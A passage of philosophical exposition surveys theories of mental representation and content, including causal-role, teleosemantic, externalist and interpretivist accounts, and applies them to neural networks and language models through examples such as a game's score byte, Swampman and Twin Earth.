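On a causal-role theory, a state's content depends on its effects as well as its causes. Geiger and colleagues cite Block, Robert Cummins and others for the idea that a state gets its meaning from its place in a larger working system. Some defenders hold that content consists entirely in this role. Geiger and colleagues leave that open, since they take the content of a system's inputs and outputs for granted.

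In the algorithm for comparing two pairs, when the second pair is two faces, the variable B2 is 1 when their expressions match, and the algorithm's answer depends on B2 in a way that fits this. On this theory, that is enough for B2 to mean "those two faces have the same expression".

The two units that realise B2 in the hand-built network inherit this content only as a pair. One of them is 0 both when its inputs are equal and when the second input is larger, so both units are needed to tell a match from a mismatch. A description of each unit separately would therefore leave the content out. For variables that training has spread over many units, Geiger and colleagues mention the philosopher Nicholas Shea's suggestion that the vehicle could be a set of points in the space of possible activations.

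The theory is less clear about the byte in SCORE, because the game and the car-park counter run the same routine. The two bytes can differ in content only if a state's role extends beyond the chip to the targets and the minibuses, in which case the surroundings help to determine the content.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, drew on philosophy of this kind to propose criteria that researchers can apply to a language model. A pattern of activations represents a property, in the context of a given task, if it meets three conditions:

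- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property.

Information alone is easy to find. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off a network's activations, may succeed even if the network never uses that information. Landau and Keren also describe a proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models have more accidental correlations between activations and properties. Testing the second condition requires changing the activations and checking whether the system's performance changes with them.

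B2 meets all three conditions. It varies with whether the expressions match, and the final answer depends on it. If both faces are smiling and someone sets B2 to 0, B2 has the wrong value, and the answer will also be wrong as long as the first pair is registered correctly. The byte in SCORE also meets them. It goes up as the player earns points, the display routine uses it, and a leftover carry can make it 31 when the player has earned 30.

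But the criteria apply only once someone has specified a task. The programmer did that for SCORE by deciding that the program should show the player's points. Nobody specified a task for the brain, so the criteria don't determine what makes something a brain's task.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to two features of Harding's proposal, one of which is the third condition. The paper attributes to Harding the view that correct representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure, and replies that neither explains anything on its own. For example, a child may register correctly that two faces match and still press the wrong button. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which proposes tests for beliefs, treats the condition as redundant for its purposes.

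Researchers may not need a separate experiment to check for misrepresentation, but without some account of error, the contents "dog" and "dog, or horse in poor light" fit the evidence equally well.

The other objection is that tying representation to particular tasks makes explanations less general. If a child who can compare faces can also compare arrows, a single state that represents sameness in both tasks would explain why, while a separate claim for each task would not.

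### Whether a near miss is a mistake

A network might answer correctly for every pair of faces except one. When it receives a particular smile and grimace, the units that register a match enter their usual state for matching faces, and the network answers "same". It seems obvious that the units are misrepresenting the two faces.

But Geiger and colleagues' general point about near misses implies that the network perfectly implements a longer algorithm, "check whether the expressions are the same, or whether this is that smile with that grimace". If the best-fitting algorithm fixes the content, the units represent this longer condition, and represent it correctly. This is Fodor's disjunction problem again, with algorithms in place of causes. The network's answer counts as a mistake only if we prefer the simpler algorithm, even though it fits the network less well.

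One reason to prefer the simple algorithm is that it may better predict the network's answers on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that people and networks both generalise in ways that fit short descriptions, and that some networks first memorise answers and then gradually switch to a general method. They also cite Huang and colleagues, who located variables inside language models and used them to predict how the models would handle variants of a task. For example, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two numbers might be given the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. Someone who has seen the face network handle a thousand pairs correctly should therefore expect its next answer to match the simple algorithm's.

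This is a good reason to use the simple algorithm, but it gives little reason to think that the network makes an error when it departs from that algorithm. The ideal gas law is simpler than an exact description of steam and often predicts well enough, but we don't count it as an error when steam under high pressure departs from the law. Once someone has discovered the case of the smile and the grimace, the longer algorithm also predicts better, and it needs only one extra clause.

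Geiger and colleagues also appeal to correction by a larger system, citing Cameron Buckner. Such correction at least gives the network a standard that it can fail to meet. A child who says "same", sees her teacher shake his head and answers differently next time is moving towards the simple algorithm. But a network whose weights no longer change has no tendency to move towards it. If the network's exceptional answer is a mistake, the correction that makes it one must have happened during training.

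### Functions that come from the past

Teleosemantic theories explain content using the kind of function a heart has. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function. A common explanation is that animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, while the noise contributed nothing. A heart that stops pumping has therefore failed, whether or not anyone judges that it has.

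Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, describes a version by Fred Dretske based on learning. A light comes on when there is a peanut on an animal's right. The animal reaches to the right, gets the peanut, and becomes more likely to reach that way when it next sees the light. The light may correlate with many other things, such as a closed switch in the apparatus, but the peanut explains why reaching was rewarded. So the state the light now produces in the animal means there is a peanut on the right, and if the light comes on when there isn't one, the state is wrong.

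Ruth Millikan's theory is based mainly on evolution. Her best-known example is the honeybee dance. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances, and the direction and length of the dance vary with the direction and distance of the nectar. The other bees, which Millikan calls the consumers of the signal, fly off accordingly. Two seconds of vertical waggling might send them 400 metres towards the sun. In the past, that behaviour helped hives to survive when there was nectar at that distance and in that direction, so the dance means that there is nectar there. It doesn't mean "do this and the hive will survive", because survival explains every dance equally well and the content has to be specific to this one.

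On Millikan's theory, the conditions in which something performs its function may be rare. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, although that is what sperm are for. Similarly, a signal could be wrong most of the time and still have its meaning, provided that the occasions when it was right explain why it exists.

On this theory, a state at any level can have content if something consumes it. SCORE's consumer would be the display routine, though its function comes from a programmer rather than from evolution. In the pair-matching network, the second layer might count as the consumer of the first. Shea doubts that this works in general. If a consumer's output is itself an internal representation, the consumer's success may depend on what that output represents, which could make the explanation circular. Brains are a harder case because their connections run forwards, backwards and sideways, which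 makes it difficult to identify separate consumers.

Shea also thinks a mechanism's evolved function is often too general to fix the content of what an animal learns through it. Babies may have a mechanism that evolved specifically to recognise individual people. If so, when a baby learns his father's face, the mechanism's evolved function and the fact that he has been seeing his father together make the new state about his father. But if someone learns a loon's song through a mechanism that evolved to find patterns in any kind of sound, the evolved function doesn't determine whether the new state is about loons, this loon, or a pattern of sound.

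### Shea's account

Shea's starting point is that scientists use content to explain how a system does something successfully. He calls the relevant achievements task functions. An outcome is a task function if the system produces it across a range of inputs and circumstances, and if something has stabilised it. Evolution can stabilise an outcome, as can learning from feedback or, in living things, the outcome's contribution to the organism's own survival. Deliberate design can take the place of all these processes.

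An internal state then gets its content from a relation to the world that helps explain how the system performs its task. Often this is a correlation, like the one between the light and the peanut, but it can also be a match in structure, as when a map's layout matches a town's. Shea doesn't require a consumer for each state, but he does require real vehicles, meaning identifiable physical states whose interactions explain the behaviour. A pattern across thousands of neurons could be one, so the account allows content at higher levels as long as the states there help cause the behaviour.

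In a reply to critics, Shea agrees that many of a system's outputs are not successes of the kind that correct representation explains. He proposes that, in many central cases in cognitive science, the outputs that count as successes are those that are task functions. This is his hypothesis about what scientists' explanations have in common, and he doesn't claim that the scientists would put it this way themselves.

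On this account, the byte in SCORE represents points because someone designed the program to show points and the byte's correlation with them explains how the program does so. The same byte in the car-park counter represents people. Both bytes have derived content, as does the hand-built pair-matching network, because their content depends on what a designer had in mind.

A trained network's states might have content that people did not directly assign. Suppose training adjusts the weights whenever the network misjudges whether two faces have the same expression. This feedback stabilises correct answers, which the network produces because the activity of a group of units correlates with matching expressions. The group then represents that the expressions match, and people influenced that content only by choosing the training examples.

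History also provides a reason, one that doesn't rely on simplicity, to leave the near miss out of the content. The network may treat one smile and one grimace as a match, but doing so never contributed to a correct answer, so it doesn't help explain why the units are as they are. But if faces with the same expression always had the same mouth shape in the training examples, then "same expression" and "same mouth shape" explain the past successes equally well. If the network later meets two faces with the same expression but different mouth shapes, its history doesn't determine which answer would be a mistake.

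### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. The copy, Swampman, behaves just as Davidson would. *What really lives in the swamp* describes how philosophers have used this case to object to teleosemantics. Swampman would give thoughtful answers to questions, which seems as clear a case of representation as there could be, but he has no evolutionary history. If he has representations without that history, teleosemantics is false.

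The philosopher Rosa Cao adds that historical theories fit badly with scientific practice. Psychologists and neuroscientists posit representations freely, usually by studying how a brain works now rather than how it came to work that way.

Millikan replies that Swampman doesn't belong to the same kind as human beings, because people form a kind through their shared ancestry. In her view, that ancestry is why conclusions drawn from one person usually hold for another. Shea thinks this only postpones the problem, because predictions about Swampman would be just as accurate as predictions about Davidson. This suggests that the two share some present property that makes the predictions work.

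Shea replies that content explains success, and when Swampman is first created there is no success to explain. Swampman is disposed to move in various ways, but nothing yet makes some of those movements successes and others failures. Once he starts to learn from feedback and does things that keep him alive, his behaviour acquires task functions and his states acquire content. Shea's theory therefore requires only a short, recent history. Shea also gives little weight to intuitions about imaginary cases, since he aims to find out what does the explaining in science.

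The reply is convincing about Swampman's first instant, but less so about his first minute. Suppose he walks out of the swamp and steps round a tree. The natural explanation is that he registered where the tree was, and that explanation seems no worse for the first tree than for the hundredth. A defender of the account has to say that avoiding the first tree wasn't yet a success in the relevant sense. This is a weakness, though perhaps a small one in a theory that handles ordinary animals well.

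This problem is worse for machines. Suppose someone sets a network's weights by tossing coins and happens to get exactly the weights of a network trained to compare faces. The two networks will always give the same answers. The coin-tossed network doesn't learn, and because it isn't an organism, it can't gain a function on Shea's account by contributing to its own survival. Unless later training or someone's design gives it a function, his account implies that none of its states will ever represent anything, however many faces it compares correctly.

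### Whether training is the right kind of history

Most networks get their weights by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), weights acquire functions by helping to reduce the error, much as biological traits acquire functions through natural selection by helping organisms survive.

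Gradient descent is only partly like natural selection. Natural selection acts on a varied population in which some members leave more offspring than others. Gradient descent usually changes a single network, calculating what would improve it rather than trying random variants and keeping the best. This difference matters for Millikan, who says that learning creates new functions directly only when it involves its own selection process. It matters less for Dretske, whose theory doesn't require learning to resemble natural selection, and for Shea, who requires only that feedback has stabilised the outcome. Landau and Keren conclude that, on Shea's view, a language model's lack of an evolutionary past need not be a decisive obstacle.

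If training does create functions, it is still an open question which functions a language model has. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts the next word or word fragment in a huge collection of text, and the error measures how far the prediction was from the actual text. If the text wrongly says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, training rewards the model for predicting "Sydney". True continuations are often probable, but *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that only the probability drives the changes to the weights, so pre-training stabilises a tendency to produce probable rather than true text.

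The same work takes a different view of fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which the feedback depends on how good the model's responses are. On this view, fine-tuning tends to select against false or incoherent responses because they are false or incoherent. This seems right, but when the feedback comes from people's ratings, fine-tuning also rewards falsehoods that the raters miss. Judged strictly by this history, the model's function might be to produce responses that raters approve of.

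*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also describes the difficulty of identifying a function in pre-training that concerns the world and not just words. It discusses two possible solutions that Coelho Mollo and Millière have suggested. A model might acquire such a function during use, from examples in a user's prompt. Or the training text itself might contain the standards of correctness for some narrow subjects. For instance, records of a game could be enough for a model to infer the rules.

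The case of games suggests a more general reply, which is that a task function and the contents that explain it can concern different things. The bee's dance helps the hive survive, but it is about the location of nectar. Similarly, a model's task might be to predict the next move in the written record of a chess game, while the state that explains its success correlates with the position on the board. On Shea's account, that state could be about the board even though training rewarded only predicting text. But the earlier moves in the record determine the position, so the state correlates equally well with a complicated fact about the preceding text. Whether the board or the text better explains the model's success is much the same question as whether the learned birdsong is about loons or about sounds.

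### Twin Earth

Some philosophers think a state's content depends more on the system's present surroundings than on its past. In a thought experiment from the 1970s, Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. Before the discovery of chemistry, a woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth could have been alike in everything that matters to how they think. (Her brain contains H2O and her double's contains XYZ, but that seems irrelevant.) Yet when they say "water", the woman on Earth is talking about H2O and her double about XYZ.

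If Putnam is right, nothing inside the two women determines what their words or beliefs are about. This holds however abstractly one describes their brains, because their neurons, algorithms and reasoning all match. A defender of causal roles can answer that the women share something important, since both will reach for a glass of the local liquid when they are thirsty. They do share this, and psychologists may often want to describe it, but it doesn't show that the women are thinking about the same liquid.

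Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply this view, called externalism, to artificial networks. They imagine a system called SmartCredit that gives Lucie a credit score of 550, so she is refused a mortgage. Lucie asks what one number inside the network, 13,483, says about her, and the bank replies that it means nothing by itself. She could look for content in larger parts of the network instead. Cappelen and Dever consider whether human content might similarly depend on some "higher level" of computational organisation, with groups of neurons or whole brain regions doing the representing. They think that anyone who searches only at such levels is looking in the wrong place.

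Cappelen and Dever describe this mistake as looking for a "vertical" explanation when a "horizontal" one is needed. They compare it with trying to find out what makes money valuable by examining dollar bills, krone coins and gold doubloons. An investigator who finds no explanation in the atoms moves up to the molecules, and then to the threads in the paper and the ridges on the coins. None of these levels explains the value, which depends on how people use the objects.

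For SmartCredit, the horizontal explanation would include its training. Engineers gave it millions of old cases and adjusted it until its scores matched those of human credit assessors. Trained on different examples, the same starting network could have become a system for judging people's political affiliations. A programmer also can't change the content just by declaring it changed. In a dialogue in the book, a programmer makes an app that detects cancerous moles display "Subject is guilty of second degree murder" instead of a diagnosis. One speaker protests that the app's whole training history made it a mole detector, and that a perverse message wouldn't turn it into legal software.

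Cappelen and Dever treat some ordinary programs differently, such as a short one that tests whether 5,009 is prime by trying to divide it by every smaller whole number from 2 upwards. They think it is clear why its output means that 5,009 is prime, since a prime number is one with no such divisors. But they acknowledge in a note that this assumes the program's operations already stand for division. The machine's voltages alone don't establish that, just as they don't establish whether a gate computes AND or OR.

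### What the inside settles and what it leaves open

The comparison with money is helpful, but it makes a system's internal organisation seem less important than it is. A banknote buys things only because people recognise it and respond to it. The byte in SCORE changes the display whether or not anyone recognises it as a score, and a thirsty woman's belief about where the water is helps to move her hand. Because these states have their effects within a system, the system's organisation matters to them in a way that the threads in a banknote don't matter to its value.

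This suggests that internal organisation fixes which state is the vehicle, and surroundings fix what that state is about. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a forum post about research on the inner workings of AI models, similarly separates the two questions. Researchers may want to know both which properties an image classifier responds to, such as fur or feathers, and where in the network it encodes them, but answering one question doesn't answer the other.

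Externalists can accept this. Cappelen and Dever explicitly allow that a person's internal state may help fix content, but deny that it does so alone. In the Twin Earth case, the two women have the same vehicle, which plays the same part in their thinking but is connected to a different liquid for each of them. In the game and the car park, the byte in SCORE is the vehicle because the routine adds to it and displays it, and its connections to targets or minibuses make it about points or people. In a network that compares faces, a group of units is a vehicle because of how later layers use it, and the link between the inputs and real faces makes the group about expressions.

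Some philosophers hold that content has two parts, a state's causal links to the world and its role in thinking. Eliasmith calls these views two-factor theories. He argues that they have their own difficulties and looks for a single factor that could explain both parts. One obvious worry is that nothing in such a theory seems to require the two factors to match. A state could be causally linked to horses but have the role of a thought about water, making a thirsty person reach for a glass.

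The division isn't exact, because surroundings can also settle questions that seem internal. For example, the 6502's adder leaves open whether the same byte stands for 37 or for 218. If the player has earned 37 points, the first reading makes the byte correct and the second makes it badly wrong, as the second would throughout almost every game. Under the second reading, the byte is reliably correct only if it means that the player is 218 points short of 255, the largest number one byte can hold, which is another way of saying that the player has 37 points.

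## Theories on which content is a description supplied by an interpreter

Reading the byte in SCORE as 37 rather than 218 makes sense of the game. Some philosophers think content is never much more than this. On their view, a state represents whatever it represents under a description that makes good sense of the system. They disagree about whether the system alone determines which description that is or whether it also depends on what the interpreter wants to explain.

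### The program that wanted its queen out early

Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance is to use its physical state and the laws of physics, which for a chip means following the voltages. The design stance is to assume that it works as its designers intended, and so predict that the ADC instruction will add. The intentional stance is to treat it as a rational agent and predict its behaviour from its beliefs and desires, much as Newell did at his knowledge level.

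Someone playing against a chess program could in principle use any of the three stances, but only the intentional stance is quick enough to help her during a game. It is also the riskiest, since it fails if the chip is faulty and also if the program plays badly.

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program complain that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. This is useful to know because an opponent can gain time by chasing the queen around the board, even though no line of the rival program contained a statement to that effect.

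For example, suppose a program scores positions by counting the squares its pieces can move to. After both sides have advanced the king's pawn two squares, White's queen can move to 4 squares from its starting square, but from h5, on the right-hand edge of the board, it could move to 13. The program will therefore tend to bring its queen out, although its code only counts squares.

Dennett concludes that the belief belongs to the whole program and needs no matching part inside it. He thinks many human beliefs are similar. A man who has never considered whether trout own umbrellas believes that they don't, and it would be surprising if his brain had stored a sentence about it. Jerry Fodor, who thought that beliefs are sentences in an internal code, replied that a machine need not store its rules but must store the data that the rules work on. The program may contain nothing about bringing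 the queen out early, but it must record where the queen is. Fodor seems right about chess programs, but his reply doesn't refute Dennett's point about the queen.

Mind Hacks' *Dennett on chess and artificial intelligence* (2007) summarises Dennett's view as the claim that beliefs are just theories people use to understand a creature or a computer. This overstates the role of observers, because Dennett also held that the patterns these theories describe are real. The rival program would have lost time with its queen even if nobody had noticed the habit.

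In *Two Black Boxes*, Dennett (1992) tells a fable about what someone might miss by only tracing the machinery. A wire connects box A, which has two buttons, to box B. Pressing either button sends B 10,000 bits, in a different pattern each time. One button always makes a red light flash on B, and the other always makes a green one flash. Scientists open B and follow the bits through billions of ordinary operations. They can explain any particular flash, but not why each button always produces the same colour. The explanation is that each box stores many facts about the world in its own code. One button makes A send a statement that is true according to its store, the other makes it send a false one, and B checks the statement against its own facts.

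The two databases have different authors, and the obvious reason they agree is that both are mostly true. This is a reply to a critic who might say that the lights track agreement between the databases rather than truth, since an error in both would also produce a red flash.

### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argues for "psychologism", the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing behind it. His argument challenges the view that being predictable from the intentional stance is enough for having beliefs, because on that view it shouldn't matter how a machine produces its behaviour.

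Block criticizes a definition of intelligence based on the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about two hundred lines imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. Given "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind about the user's father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore removes the judge and considers a stricter definition, on which a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

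Block then imagines a machine that meets this definition for an hour. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation that could fit into that time. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth. Every answer is sensible, but Block thinks the machine is about as intelligent as a toaster.

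Nobody could build Block's machine. If people had only a thousand remarks to choose from at each turn, a twenty-turn conversation could go 10⁶⁰ ways, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Block replies that his argument is about what intelligence is, so the machine only needs to be possible in principle. Dennett answers that any machine people could actually build would need a far more efficient way to produce sensible replies, so good conversation remains excellent evidence of thought. This is a good defence of the test, but it doesn't show that the behaviour would be enough on its own for thought.

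Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine isn't intelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings. He compares it to a man who woos someone with poetry a friend is whispering to him. The comparison is apt, but a transcript wouldn't reveal the whispering, so the comparison only helps if the source of the words counts as part of the behaviour. Counting it abandons the claim that the pattern of replies is enough for intelligence.

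Block thinks a being can be intelligent without being like humans inside. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds work on quite different principles, and says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He claims only that some ways of producing behaviour, such as looking up every reply, rule out intelligence. Anyone who agrees with him needs more than successful prediction to decide whether a system has beliefs.

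### Egan's mathematical content and gloss

Frances Egan focuses more on how scientists explain an ability such as seeing. In *How to Think about Mental Content* (2013), she argues that their theories involve two kinds of content, which serve different purposes.

One of her examples is David Marr's theory of early vision. Marr proposed that a filter in the visual system smooths the image on the retina and then finds where the brightness changes sharply. The table shows a simplified version of this filter, without the smoothing, for a row of six points. Each value in the bottom row is the sum of the brightness of a point's two neighbours, minus twice the point's own brightness.

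| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Result | – | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 | – |

The result changes from positive to negative between points 3 and 4, where the brightness jumps. Marr called such a change a zero-crossing.

In Egan's terms, the filter's inputs and outputs have mathematical content, because they represent the numbers that go into and come out of this function. That description would still apply if the filter were part of a hearing system, or if light behaved differently. Her other example is a theory of reaching, in which the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's. If the hand is 10 cm to the right and 5 cm forward, and a cup is 30 cm to the right and 20 cm forward, the hand has to move 20 cm right and 15 cm forward. A sailor who knows where his ship and some buried treasure are relative to his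 home port can find his course with the same calculation.

A vision scientist will also say that the filter helps the brain represent edges. Egan calls this cognitive content and regards it as a gloss, an informal way to connect the mathematics with the ability the scientist wanted to explain. The theory itself consists of the function, the procedure and physical structures that compute it, and facts about the surroundings, for example that sharp changes in brightness often occur at the boundaries of objects.

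To show that the gloss depends partly on the scientist, Egan imagines a visual mechanism, Visua, whose states vary with the edges of nearby objects. Twin Visua, on another planet, is physically identical and computes the same function by the same method. But light behaves differently there, so the same states vary with shadows, which help the local animals find their way around. Scientists on Earth would say the mechanism represents edges, while scientists on the other planet would say it represents shadows.

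Now an editor wants one textbook to sell on both planets. The author coins a word, "edgedow", that covers both edges and shadows, and says the mechanism represents edgedows. Egan thinks this is as scientifically respectable as "edge". But readers on Earth dislike the book because they wanted to know how they see edges and need an appendix to find out. The editor gives up on a single edition for both planets. For Egan, the choice between "edge" and "edgedow" depends on what will be clear to a given audience, and nothing in the mechanism could settle it.

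Misrepresentation also depends on the gloss. If a shadow on Earth puts Visua in the state that normally goes with an edge, Visua has still computed its usual function correctly. It has misrepresented the shadow only relative to the task of finding objects. Visua can make a mathematical error only if its mechanism malfunctions.

Mathematical content isn't completely fixed either, as the two readings of the 6502's adder show. Egan can accept this, because she says even mathematical content reflects a practical preference, in this case for describing mechanisms with functions people already understand well.

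Egan's book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) extends the account to everyday beliefs and to perception. In her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she makes three general claims: treating a state as a representation doesn't require any special relation between the state and what it is about, the same state could have had a different content or none, and people always attribute content for some practical purpose. Orlandi's review of the book, *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (2026), reports that Egan compares beliefs with temperatures. Saying that a room is at 20°C uses a number to pick out a physical condition that isn't itself a number. Similarly, saying that someone believes it is raining uses a sentence to pick out a state of the person, which needn't have the structure of a sentence.

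### Whether content explains success

A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which are usually flies. Egan says that scientists can describe its visual state as meaning "fly" when explaining the frog's place in its environment, "food" when explaining its survival, or "small dark moving thing" when explaining how its eyes guide its tongue. Orlandi objects that being unable to say exactly what the frog's neurons represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that scientists' interests decide what they represent. Orlandi adds that a barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on where it is and what it measures, but it still measures something in each case.

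Shea thinks causes can narrow the choice of content. Suppose a cell in a rat's brain fires when the rat is at a certain place in a maze, and the rat then takes an efficient route to food. The cell's firing also correlates with a black dot on the floor there. But the route leads to food because the rat is at that place, not because of the dot. Since the food reinforced the behaviour, the cell represents the place. Similarly, a fly's being black doesn't help the frog survive. Shea admits that causes may not decide between "fly" and "flying nutritious object", so interests could still have a role there, though a much smaller one than Egan gives them.

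Egan also argues that correlations between an animal's inner states and its surroundings already explain how it succeeds, without anyone calling them content. Shea replies that these correlations can explain why the rat reliably ends up at the food, but not why ending up there counts as a success. He explains the success by the fact that getting food stabilised the behaviour. Egan could add this history to her theory and still decline to call any of it content. Much of the disagreement would then be about the word "content", but they could still disagree about whether the causal facts determine one content or leave several equally good ones.

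Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's two conditions for content to be explanatory. The first is that scientists identify a state partly by its content, so that changing the content would change the system. The second is that a natural relation, rather than convenience, fixes the content. He argues that Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition meets both conditions, because the system's own ability to discriminate and decode limits what its states could be about. Egan might answer that if content changes only when these abilities change, the explanation comes from the abilities rather than the content.

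In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies raise a different objection to Egan's view that the vehicles are real even though their content is a gloss. Experimenters find vehicles by looking for brain activity that correlates with something, such as a feature of a stimulus, and provisionally taking the activity to represent it. They may then decide that the vehicle is the timing of a cell's spikes rather than their rate, or a whole population of cells rather than one. Mace and Roskies conclude that content can't be outside the theory if scientists need it to identify the theory's parts.

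Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, says that the stimulus feature helps to determine content but isn't content, and that its relation to the brain activity is part of her theory. A provisional description can help scientists discover a mechanism without being essential to it. This seems a fair answer, since people often find things using descriptions that they later drop. But she still has to explain why such states deserve to be called representations. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* develops this objection, arguing that if a view like Egan's is right, some forms of cognition have no content.

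### Schweizer's argument that content does no work

Schweizer, in *Cognitive Computation sans Representation*, accepts that conclusion for computation in general and doesn't keep even Egan's mathematical content. Swapping what the 0s and 1s stand for turns OR into AND in a Turing machine, as it does in Sprevak's gate, but the machine's instructions stay the same. They refer only to the shape of a symbol and the machine's current state, so what the symbol means can't affect what the machine does next.

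According to Schweizer, content also does nothing at the physical level, because once a machine carries out the procedure, its physical properties cause everything that happens. Things outside a machine can affect it only by changing something inside it. If strong sunlight makes a laptop overheat and malfunction, engineers explain the fault by what happened to its components, without supposing that any of its states is about the sun. Schweizer thinks the same is true of brains. He accepts that they contain maps and other structures that track their surroundings, but he regards talk of what these are about as convenient shorthand.

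He is even more doubtful about beliefs. A frog's brain state can at least correlate with flies, but he sees nothing in a person's brain or dealings with the world that could correspond to the content of "There is no greatest prime number". In his view, the meanings of such sentences belong to a public language, and a theory of what goes on inside a speaker is a separate project.

The argument about physical causes would also imply that the program has no causal role, as in Kim's exclusion argument. Schweizer needs to avoid this result because he thinks computation is the key to explaining the mind. He could borrow List and Menzies's idea that a cause is what makes a difference. Changing the procedure changes which digits appear on the screen. Content makes no difference to the digits, since they stay the same if the same procedure counts car-park visitors instead of points.

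Whether the machine is counting points in a game or people in a car park affects whether its digits are right, since 65 may be correct for the game and wrong for the car park. Schweizer can describe this by listing the machine's states and counting the points or the people, but his description would still include the relation between them and omit only the word "content". He also claims that nobody could be mistaken about what an inner state is really about. This is hard to believe, because someone who said that the rat's cell represents the price of butter would be wrong, not just unhelpful.

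### The best overall interpretation

Donald Davidson and David Lewis required the interpreter to do more than pick a convenient description. Davidson imagined an interpreter who doesn't know a speaker's language but can observe which sentences the speaker accepts and in what circumstances. She can't work out what the sentences mean without knowing what the speaker believes, or vice versa, so she has to work out both together. She does this by assuming that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent, which Davidson called the principle of charity. Lewis started from all the physical facts about a person and asked which beliefs, desires and meanings would fit them best. For instance, the person's beliefs should be reasonable given the evidence, and their actions should serve their desires.

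On this approach, content is whatever the best interpretation of the whole person would assign, even if nobody carries out that interpretation. A castaway whom no one will ever meet still has beliefs, because there are facts about which interpretation would fit her best. So her thoughts don't have derived content in the way a score does, and there is no regress of interpreters.

The problem is that more than one interpretation may fit the same behavior. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella to work. An interpreter could explain this by saying that she thinks rain is as likely as not and mildly dislikes getting wet, or that she thinks rain is unlikely but hates getting wet. Below, the strength of her dislikes is given in arbitrary units, and she is indifferent to anything not listed.

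| | Rain as likely as not | Rain unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Her probability of rain | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Cost of getting wet | 8 | 20 |
| Cost of carrying an umbrella on a dry day | 2 | 1.25 |
| Expected cost of taking the umbrella | 1 | 1 |
| Expected cost of leaving it at home | 4 | 4 |

The "unlikely" interpretation multiplies everything at stake in the rain by 2.5 and everything at stake in dry weather by 0.625. These factors exactly cancel the change in probability, so both interpretations predict the same choice whenever the outcome depends on whether it rains, not just in choices about umbrellas. Offering her a bet on the weather wouldn't distinguish them, because on the "unlikely" interpretation winning a pound matters more to her when it is raining.

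If the sky would make a sensible person think rain as likely as not, charity favours the interpretation on which she thinks so too, which also avoids giving her an odd attitude to money. She might also say what she thinks the chances are, but an interpreter has to work out what her words mean as well. Davidson pointed out that if everything had exactly one shadow, one could take each name to refer to a thing's shadow and take "barks" to mean "is the shadow of something that barks". "Rex barks" would then be true in the same circumstances as before. Lewis answered that some properties are more natural than others, and that the better interpretation uses the more natural ones. Davidson was content to leave some choices open, and compared them to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius.

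Egan uses the same comparison, and Orlandi complains that it isn't clear what choosing a different scale would mean for beliefs. One possible answer comes from the umbrella case, where one interpretation is a rescaled version of the other. But 20°C and 68°F are the same temperature, whereas thinking that rain is as likely as not and thinking that it is unlikely seem to be different states of mind. If both interpretations were equally good by every standard, Davidson would have to say there was no fact about which state she was in.

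### Brains and pocket calculators

Schweizer holds that neither a brain's states nor a pocket calculator's have genuine content, although the brain runs far more complicated procedures and is much better adjusted to its surroundings.

Egan also finds no difference in kind between living and artificial computers. She says her mathematical descriptions apply to both, so a patch of brain that added two numbers would have the same mathematical content as a calculator that did. Scientists describe the brain's states as about edges or cups because they want to explain seeing and reaching. A calculator's job is arithmetic, so there is less need to describe its states in this way. She thinks a theory of the mind would fail if it simply assumed states with original content, because such content is part of what the theory should explain.

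Dennett allows that some systems have more content than others. Someone could say that a calculator believes 2 + 2 is 4 and wants to display the truth, but they could predict the same behavior more simply from the instruction booklet. With a person, we can use the intentional stance to predict a great deal that nobody could work out in any other way. In his view, genuine content is just what such predictions reliably pick out, and a chess program has more of it than a calculator and much less than a person.

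Only the approach of Davidson and Lewis draws a sharp difference between a person and a calculator. It requires a system that responds to evidence and has desires that explain what it does, with enough of both to make some interpretations better than others. A person meets these requirements, but a calculator has no desires and responds to nothing around it except its keys, so it has no beliefs even on the best interpretation. Its digits still stand for numbers, but only because people read them that way.

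## An experiment that applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor

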